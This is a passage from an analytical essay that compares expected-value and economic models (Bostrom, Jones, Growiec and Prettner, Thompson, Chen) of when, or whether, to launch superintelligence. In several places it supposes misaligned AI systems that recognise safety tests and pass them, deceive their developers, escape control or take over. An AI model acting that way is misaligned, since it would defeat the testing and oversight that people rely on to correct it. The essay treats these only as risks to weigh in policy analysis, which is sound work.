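Real tests would fall between these extremes. With the earlier test, which 95% of aligned systems and 30% of misaligned ones pass, the policy is worth 17.59 if builders wait out the delay and then launch only if the system passes. If 90% of misaligned systems could pass, the same policy would be worth 15.81, slightly less than ignoring the test. A system that failed would still have a 46% chance of being aligned, above the 31% needed to justify launching, so builders would be wrong to stop. Bostrom also models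 safety tests, and finds that the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they do not, instead of setting a launch date in advance.

This explains how someone like Yudkowsky can support a ban today and still think a permanent one would be a terrible loss. If the chance of alignment is 2% now, people gain 7.49 by not trying now. If that chance would rise to 50% after a long delay, and builders could recognise success, people would lose 8.75 by never trying.

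The figure of 19.03 is too high because it omits the deaths and dangers of the waiting period. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project called for postponing superintelligence to 2040, which is roughly the length of delay a government might consider. At today's rate, about 800 million people would die by then, a tenth of everyone now alive. For someone who counts only people alive today, that could reduce the value of the later attempt by up to a tenth. With the full reduction, the policy would be worth 0.9 × 16.07 + 2.96 = 17.42. A 10% chance that some other disaster ended civilisation before the attempt would cause the same reduction, regardless of which people one counts.

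*Pausing AI is positive expected value* gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if people build it by 2034 and a 70% chance if they wait until 2100. It values success at 10<sup>26</sup> dollars and deducts 1% for the delay. A commenter objected that the calculation left out the chance that civilisation would permanently collapse without superintelligence, but the author doubted that including it would change the conclusion. On those figures, waiting would be the worse choice if the chance of collapse during the wait were above about 28%, or 0.5% a year. That threshold is higher than most of the yearly risks used in earlier examples, but not high enough to justify leaving collapse out of the analysis.

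The calculation also leaves out whether people would keep to the policy. If the delay became permanent, it would be worth 8. If it broke down and a secret project tried to build superintelligence with a 20% chance of alignment, it would be worth 5.1. Considering each danger separately and ignoring losses from waiting, waiting is better than trying now unless the delay has more than a 75% chance of becoming permanent or more than a 60% chance of breaking down.

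Roussel and colleagues find that rival states have more room for a stable pause when they are moderately unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. Rapid progress removes some of that doubt, so a pause may become harder to sustain just as it becomes more urgent.

The assumed gain from delay is also uncertain, because it depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to cut the final model's monthly danger by a factor of 57. This would take at least 17 months even if developers devoted all their computing power to safety. At half the assumed productivity, it would take at least 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months Gan allows for all of development.

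Delay could also change what happens after alignment succeeds. The AI Futures Project wants to spread power across more companies and countries. If that moved ten percentage points of probability from concentrated power to broad benefit, waiting would be worth 21.23 instead of 19.03. If the ten points went to catastrophic misuse instead, waiting would be worth 18.71.

### Why ranges and dependence matter

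Changing one input at a time can make an answer look more secure than it is. In the original example, forgoing superintelligence still results in a loss of 1.18 if the chance of alignment alone is lowered to 36%, and a loss of 0.69 if the value of broad benefit alone is lowered to 32. An analyst who ran only these two tests would report that forgoing superintelligence is a loss in both cases. But if both changes are made together, the attempt is worth 7.45 and people gain 0.55 by forgoing it.

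*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (Kozlova and Yeomans, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers that put a value on flexibility in investments, such as the freedom to wait. Most relied on changing one input at a time, which misses joint effects even when a model only multiplies a price by a quantity. The problem gets worse with more inputs, and the superintelligence example has nine even before the option to wait is added. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) calculates that with ten inputs, changing one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored.

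A better test varies all three inputs at once. Suppose the chance of alignment could be 10%, 40% or 70%, an aligned superintelligence could be worth 10, 25 or 50, and the tool-only world could be worth 2, 8 or 30. The three values for each input are equally likely and the inputs are independent, so there are 27 equally likely combinations. The uncertainty is about facts, not about which moral view is right.

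Using only the middle figures, we get a loss from forgoing superintelligence of 0.4 × 25 − 8 = 2. Averaged over all 27 combinations, the attempt is worth 11.3 and the tool-only world 13.3, so forgoing superintelligence is a gain of 2. The sign changes because the high values are further from the middle than the low ones, especially for the tool-only world. HM Treasury defines a central estimate as the most likely value, which may differ from the average needed to calculate an expected value.

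The individual results range from a gain of 29 to a loss of 33, and the attempt is better in 13 of the 27 cases. If people could find out which case they were in before choosing, their expected result would be 18.5. This improvement of 5.2 over keeping to tools is more than twice the difference between the expected results of the two options.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example in which single estimates produce the correct average but badly underestimate the chance that a galaxy has no intelligent life. It multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star. With every factor at its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. That implies about 100 stars with intelligent life in a galaxy of 100 billion, so a galaxy with none seems practically impossible.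 But when the factors vary across their ranges, the galaxy has none 21% of the time, even though the average is still 100.

Dependence between inputs can also change the average. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, the chance of alignment is 70% and an aligned superintelligence is worth 39. In the second, the chance is 14% and an aligned superintelligence is worth 12. The average chance is 42% and the average value is 25.5, as in the original example.

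If competent governments make both alignment and good use more likely, the 70% is paired with the 39. The attempt is worth 14.49, and forgoing it loses 6.49. If, as in the earlier example, the research that makes AI obedient also helps dictators, the 70% is paired with the 12. The attempt is worth 6.93, and forgoing it gains 1.07. Both assumptions are plausible and fit the same averages.

People also tend to underestimate how closely the steps in a long chain are connected. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to under 2%. Trump won the nomination. Passing the early stages was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, which should have raised his chances at the later ones, although one surprise does not prove that the forecast was wrong.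 The same mistake can favour either side of the argument about superintelligence, because multiplying ten steps at 80% each gives about 11% whether the steps lead to success or to catastrophe.

### Signs of a faulty calculation

Some errors are easy to spot without redoing the arithmetic. Where a figure follows an error, it shows how that error would change the original loss estimate of 2.71.

- The author gives the value of success but not its probability. Treating alignment as certain raises the cost to 17.5.
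- Every aligned superintelligence counts as a success. Ignoring misuse and concentrated power raises the cost to 8.8.
- The tool-only world is simply the present continued forever, or it has the benefits of powerful AI agents and only the risks of narrow tools.
- A danger that exists under both options appears under only one.
- The author counts the same risk twice. If the 8 already includes a 20% chance of disaster, reducing it by another 20% gives 6.4 and raises the cost to 4.31.
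- The only choices are now and never, or waiting is free and always goes to plan.
- No outcome is worse than extinction, and the author does not explain why.
- One value is so large that no plausible change to the other inputs could affect the answer. The author may be right about it, but the argument then rests on that value and needs to defend it.
- The result has decimal places but no range or break-even value. The decimals in this example only help readers to check the sums.
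- The ranges are suspiciously convenient. Saltelli and colleagues note that an honest range may run from large losses to large gains, which can tempt analysts to adjust the inputs until the result looks more useful.

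## How published estimates choose their comparison

Several published calculations allow for the possibility that a superintelligence might not be aligned, but their conclusions still differ enormously. Bostrom finds that launching one could raise the life expectancy of people alive today even if it would probably kill them, while two economists find that a risk of one in 100,000 is too high. Much of the gap comes from what each author compares and which outcomes they leave out.

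### Forty years against 1,400

In his simplest model, Bostrom allows only two options: launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He judges them by the remaining life expectancy of people alive now.

Without superintelligence, he estimates that people have an average of 40 years left to live, rounding the difference between a worldwide life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which implies an average of roughly 1,400 more years of life. If the launch fails, he assumes everyone dies at once.

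Let *x* be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence did little about ageing and people could expect only 60 more years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60 = 33%. Bostrom also allows for better lives. If each year after success were twice as good as a year now, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

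The *x* in this model is the chance that AI kills everyone, which may be lower than the chance that it is misaligned. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might let people live. For example, if AI were certain to be misaligned, but only half of misaligned systems killed everyone and the rest left people with the longer life, the risk of death would be 50%, well below the limit.

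The result also depends on assuming a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence. If people could use AI tools to raise that to 200 years, the limit would fall to 86%. At 700 years, it would be 50%.

Discounting has a bigger effect. Some people care less about a year of life the further away it is, and Bostrom uses a rate of 3% a year as his middle case. At that rate, 1,400 years count as about 33 years, and 40 years count as about 18. Putting these figures into the simple model lowers the limit from 97% to 44%.

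### Adding the choice to wait

The 97% limit applies only if the alternative is never. Bostrom's next model lets people launch later, after safety research has reduced the danger. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit from it. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after success, 1/1,400. The speed of safety progress, *r*, is about 0.105 if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. With these values, people should launch once the risk falls to 19%. Someone who cares only about living longer should therefore refuse to launch at a 50% risk, even though doing so would be far better than never launching.

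The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%.

| Risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Delays in the table are short when research is very slow, because people gain too little by waiting, and when it is very fast, because they soon have most of the benefit. Long delays make sense only when the starting risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible. If the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it, people should never launch.

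Bostrom then changes how he values the years. The next table shows one case, in which the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| What the model counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
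| Extra years gradually lose value | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting lengthens the delay at first because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that people hope to gain. If life after success is good enough, discounting can instead shorten the delay, since impatient people want the better life sooner. But even if that life were infinitely good, with these figures people should still wait while the risk is above 34%, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

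The last row allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom accounts for this with a formula from health economics in which doubling someone's discounted years of life raises the value of those years by only 67%. Risk aversion makes people more cautious about launching, but in this example it adds less than two years to the delay.

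### Pausing late and testing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then examine the system itself and use it to help with the research. He assumes very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about a year and slower progress after that. Under these assumptions, the best pause between finishing the system and deploying it widely usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of his scenarios, the policy he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth" also includes speeding up the work before the pause.

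This advice depends on developers being able to study a finished superintelligence safely. If it could deceive them or escape, the period Bostrom expects to be most productive would also be the most dangerous, and there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

A lower death rate would justify a longer pause. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten. Better medicine from AI tools would therefore both raise the value of the tool-only world and strengthen the case for waiting. He doubts that such gains would come quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach people around the world.

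His testing model starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk is 40% by the first test. A pass lowers it to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

Letting the launch date depend on these test results always helps in this model, but only slightly, because the tests are infrequent and not very informative. The benefit would be even smaller if dangerous systems could recognise the tests and pass them.

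Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and an attempt to delay could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a needed one later. If it exempted national security, the work could move to the armed forces, increasing secrecy and the risk of a coup.

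### If only some people live longer

Bostrom's simple model gives everyone the longer life. An extension that is not in his paper shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the share of people who receive 1,400 years, and suppose everyone else keeps their 40. The tolerable risk is then

1 − 40 / (1,400*c* + 40(1 − *c*)).

| Who receives the longer life | Tolerable risk of death |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% |
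| 10% of people | 77% |
| 1% of people | 25% |
| 1% of people, while the rest fall to 20 years | None |

In the last row, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 33.8 years, less than people have now. The excluded might lose years if a small group took control and neglected them, or if they lost their incomes and could no longer afford medical care. If the excluded had 20 years left to live, at least 1.5% of people would have to receive the longer life before any risk was worth taking.

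Even the 25% in the third row is generous, because it is an average in which one person who gains 1,360 years can outweigh many people who gain nothing. If people already knew who would receive the treatment, the other 99% would have no reason to accept a 25% chance of death, since they would get no benefit from it.

Access might well be wide, because treatments often become cheaper and a superintelligence that could cure ageing could presumably make the cure in large quantities. The greater danger is that whoever controls the superintelligence withholds the cure, so *c* probably depends more on who holds power than on the cost of the medicine.

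Some outcomes that people survive might also be worse than death. Suppose that, after a launch, people live either 1,400 good years or 1,400 years under a cruel regime, and that each bad year cancels out ten good ones. Launching would then make people worse off if the chance of the cruel regime were above 9%, even with no risk of extinction.

Bostrom also discusses inequality, but his main concern is who would lose most from a delay. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one. He therefore thinks society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the worst off. He rejects the argument that a longer delay is better because people have already had a full life by about seventy. He says people's doubts about living longer may come from the illness and loneliness of old age today. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or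 over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, although Bostrom made future generations central in work such as *Astronomical Waste*. Including future generations can change the result a great deal. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people alive today do best by waiting 8.8 years, which gives them an average life expectancy of 774 years and a 32% risk of extinction. If they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, they could wait about 22 years and halve the risk to 16%.

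Häggström also thinks the model ignores what people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but it is consistent with the polling mentioned earlier, in which most Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until it was safe. If he is right, a planner who launched because the average person would gain years of life would be acting against the wishes of most of the people the launch was supposed to benefit.

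His third objection is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. This seems reasonable for a decision that could kill everyone. It doesn't settle how to treat the minority, though, and people who would die during a long delay might say that nobody asked for their consent to the delay.

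Finally, Häggström worries that readers may take the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, while its narrow scope lets Bostrom answer that he only calculated what follows from one moral view.

In the paper, Bostrom leaves the question of future generations to later work. Replying to critics online, he has said that the view he modelled is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying the parts separately helps. He also points out, correctly, that governments spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future. But people can care much less about future generations and still care enough to wait. In the example above, they would only have to give up a tenth of their life expectancy.

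Bostrom has also said that the 97% figure is only the risk below which life expectancy would rise under the model's assumptions, not the risk that is acceptable. One critic pointed out that the model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people deliberately may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are good replies, but they also mean that life expectancy alone is not enough to decide whether to launch.

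### More money or more life

Economists usually measure the benefits of AI in income. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an earlier version of the article discussed in the last section, compares the extra growth from AI with a yearly risk of extinction. In its model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. People can stop using AI at any time, after which consumption stays constant forever.

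The decision depends on how much people would pay for a year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A 1% risk of losing it is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Using the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption, so people should keep using it. As they get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, and a year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop once it is worth ten times their annual consumption.

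How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called gamma.

| Gamma | Years of AI growth | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit however rich people already are. When gamma is 2 or above, the total benefit has an upper limit. With Jones's figures and a gamma of 2, life with infinite consumption would be only a sixth better than life today, so nobody should accept a one-off risk above 14% to get it.

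The assumed risk matters just as much. If it is 2% a year instead of 1%, the danger from a year of AI is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%, so stopping immediately is the best choice for any value of gamma. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the model can't be used to determine which is closer to the truth.

In this model, people who reject AI stay at today's level of consumption forever. That probably makes the alternative look worse than it is, since the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years without superintelligence. On Jones's scale with a gamma of 1, life today is worth 6 and the forty-year gamble is worth 0.67 × 10 = 6.7. A world that rejected AI but eventually doubled its consumption would also be worth about 6.7, so the gamble would have almost no advantage. This comparison slightly understates the value of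 AI, because growth also stops in the successful world once people stop using AI.

Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model adds growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

Jones finds that even with a higher gamma, people may accept a large risk of extinction if AI also helps them live longer, because extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money. If AI doubled lifespans but did not raise consumption, then without discounting, people would accept a risk of up to 50% whatever their gamma.

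Much of the difference between Jones and Bostrom comes from the benefit each weighs against the risk of death. Bostrom's main benefit is centuries of life, while the benefit in Jones's simple model is money. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence could greatly extend life should therefore tolerate much less risk than Bostrom's 97%.

### When a representative person would refuse

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. They think much faster growth requires people to hand important decisions to AI, because human decision-makers would slow growth down. In the main case, the economy then grows by 30% a year if the AI is aligned.

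In their model, people survive a takeover only if the AI is both aligned at the start and corrigible, meaning that its goals adapt correctly as people learn more and stay intact as it improves itself. People die immediately if the AI is misaligned, and later if it is aligned but not corrigible. With a 30% chance of each failure, the total risk of extinction after a takeover is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%.

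Growiec and Prettner ask when a representative person would choose this over the slower economy. Using their preferred formula, which corresponds to a gamma of 2, and a discount rate of 3%, that person would refuse in these cases:

- The chance of immediate extinction is above about one in 100,000.
- Extinction is certain to come within 379 years.
- The yearly risk of extinction keeps rising as the economy grows, however slowly.

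With a gamma of 1, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.001% to 45%. This risk also depends on patience. It ranges from 34% at a discount rate of 5% to 88% at 0.2%, because patient people care more about the fast growth that follows a success.

The limit of one in 100,000 is not credible as a measure of the risk people would accept. Their published results imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life would be worth nothing. With a gamma of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion for Jones's average American. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption, based on what Americans pay to reduce their risk of death. Using his figure in the same calculation would raise the tolerable risk to about 8%, which is still cautious but thousands of times higher.

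Another of their results conflicts with the first. They report that the representative person would accept a 30% chance of immediate extinction, followed by a second 30% chance of extinction, if the second came after at least 1,785 years. But someone who refuses a risk of one in 100,000 when success is permanent would also refuse a 30% risk when success might not last.

Growiec and Prettner's conclusion about safety spending is more secure, because it also holds with a gamma of 1. In the fast-growing economy, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner do not include the option of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, which would presumably appeal to anyone willing to give up so much.

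### When a misaligned AI leaves people alive

Both economic models count an AI that escapes control as fatal, but Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a selfish superintelligence might have reasons to spare people. If several competed for what people produce, one that took too much would lose its people to a rival. A single superintelligence would get more in the long run by leaving people enough to stay productive, as a ruler does by taxing his subjects instead of killing them. If it had no long-term interest in people, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid them in advance.

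In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish or escape from the superintelligence and it cares only about the near future. However, the argument depends on people producing something the superintelligence wants and cannot get more easily without them. A superintelligence with enough robots could mine its own metal, and it might gain more from the land people live on than from their work. Thompson therefore gives a reason to include human survival among the outcomes of failure, but not to expect it in most cases.

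Including the possibility that people survive misaligned AI can make a large difference. In Growiec and Prettner's calculation with a gamma of 1, the tolerable chance of misalignment would rise from 45% to 62% if half of misaligned AIs killed everyone and the other half left people as well off as they would have been without AI.

### Refusing AI for fear of losing out

People might also reject AI because they expect others to get the benefits. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that can block AI development by giving up 1% of its consumption forever. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest.

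At first the household receives 70% of everything people consume, and the owners of private AI companies receive the rest. Each year there is a 1% chance of a sudden leap in AI. In 5% of cases the leap causes extinction. Otherwise it raises total consumption by 50%, with one of two results for the household:

- With a probability of 70%, the household's share rises to 100%, and its consumption more than doubles.
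- With a probability of 30%, its share falls by half, and its consumption drops by 25%.

If humanity survives the leap, the household can expect its consumption to rise by more than 70% on average. It still blocks AI, because Chen assumes it is extremely risk-averse (a gamma of 10). If it could buy shares in the private companies, it could insure itself against falling behind. Its consumption would then rise by 50% in either case, and it would let development go ahead.

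The result depends on that extreme caution. Chen uses a gamma of 4 to estimate share prices in the paper, and with that value the household would not block AI. Chen also warns that the general result, as written, is correct only if extinction is left out. The formula assigns extinction a value of zero and every living person a negative value, so extinction counts as better than being alive. The numerical example still holds after this correction, because the household blocks AI even when the risk of extinction is zero.

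Here the household would turn down a gamble that makes people richer overall, only because nobody has arranged to share the gains. Chen suggests that governments could tax the AI owners and compensate everyone else. If a larger leap raised total consumption tenfold but halved the household's, a 30% tax on the owners would leave the household with about 3.5 times its original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. Like the profit shares discussed earlier, the payments would be safe only if nobody had the power to cancel them.

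### The estimates side by side

The table gives each result and shows how it changes when one missing outcome is added. The last column contains new calculations, except in the final row.

| Estimate | Without the AI | If it succeeds | If it fails | Result | With a missing outcome added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | 40 more years of life | 1,400 years for everyone | Everyone dies | Launch if the risk is below 97% | Only 1% of people live longer: below 25% |
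| Bostrom, with waiting* | 40 more years of life | 1,400 years for everyone | Everyone dies | Launch when the risk falls to 32% | Some concern for future generations: 16% |
| Jones, gamma of 1 | Today's consumption forever | 55 times today's consumption | Extinction | Accept a 33% risk | Consumption doubles without AI: almost no gain from the gamble |
| Jones, gamma of 2 | Today's consumption forever | 1.57 times today's consumption | Extinction | Accept a 4% risk | AI also doubles lifespans: accept a one-off risk of just over 50% |
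| Growiec and Prettner, gamma of 1 | Growth of 1.75% a year | Growth of 30% a year | Extinction | Accept a 45% risk | Half of failures leave people no worse off: 62% |
| Growiec and Prettner, gamma of 2 | Growth of 1.75% a year | Growth of 30% a year | Extinction | Accept a 0.001% risk | Half of failures leave people no worse off: 0.002% |
| Chen | 1% less consumption | Household consumption more than doubles | Household consumption falls by 25% | Block AI | Households can insure themselves: allow AI |

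*Starting risk of 50%, with research removing 5% of the remaining risk each year.

Adding unequal access and ordinary growth to these calculations makes forgoing superintelligence look better, while adding longer lives and the chance of surviving a failure makes it look worse. None of the calculations includes a lasting autocracy or any other future worse than extinction, and only Bostrom's includes the option of postponing the launch until it is safer.
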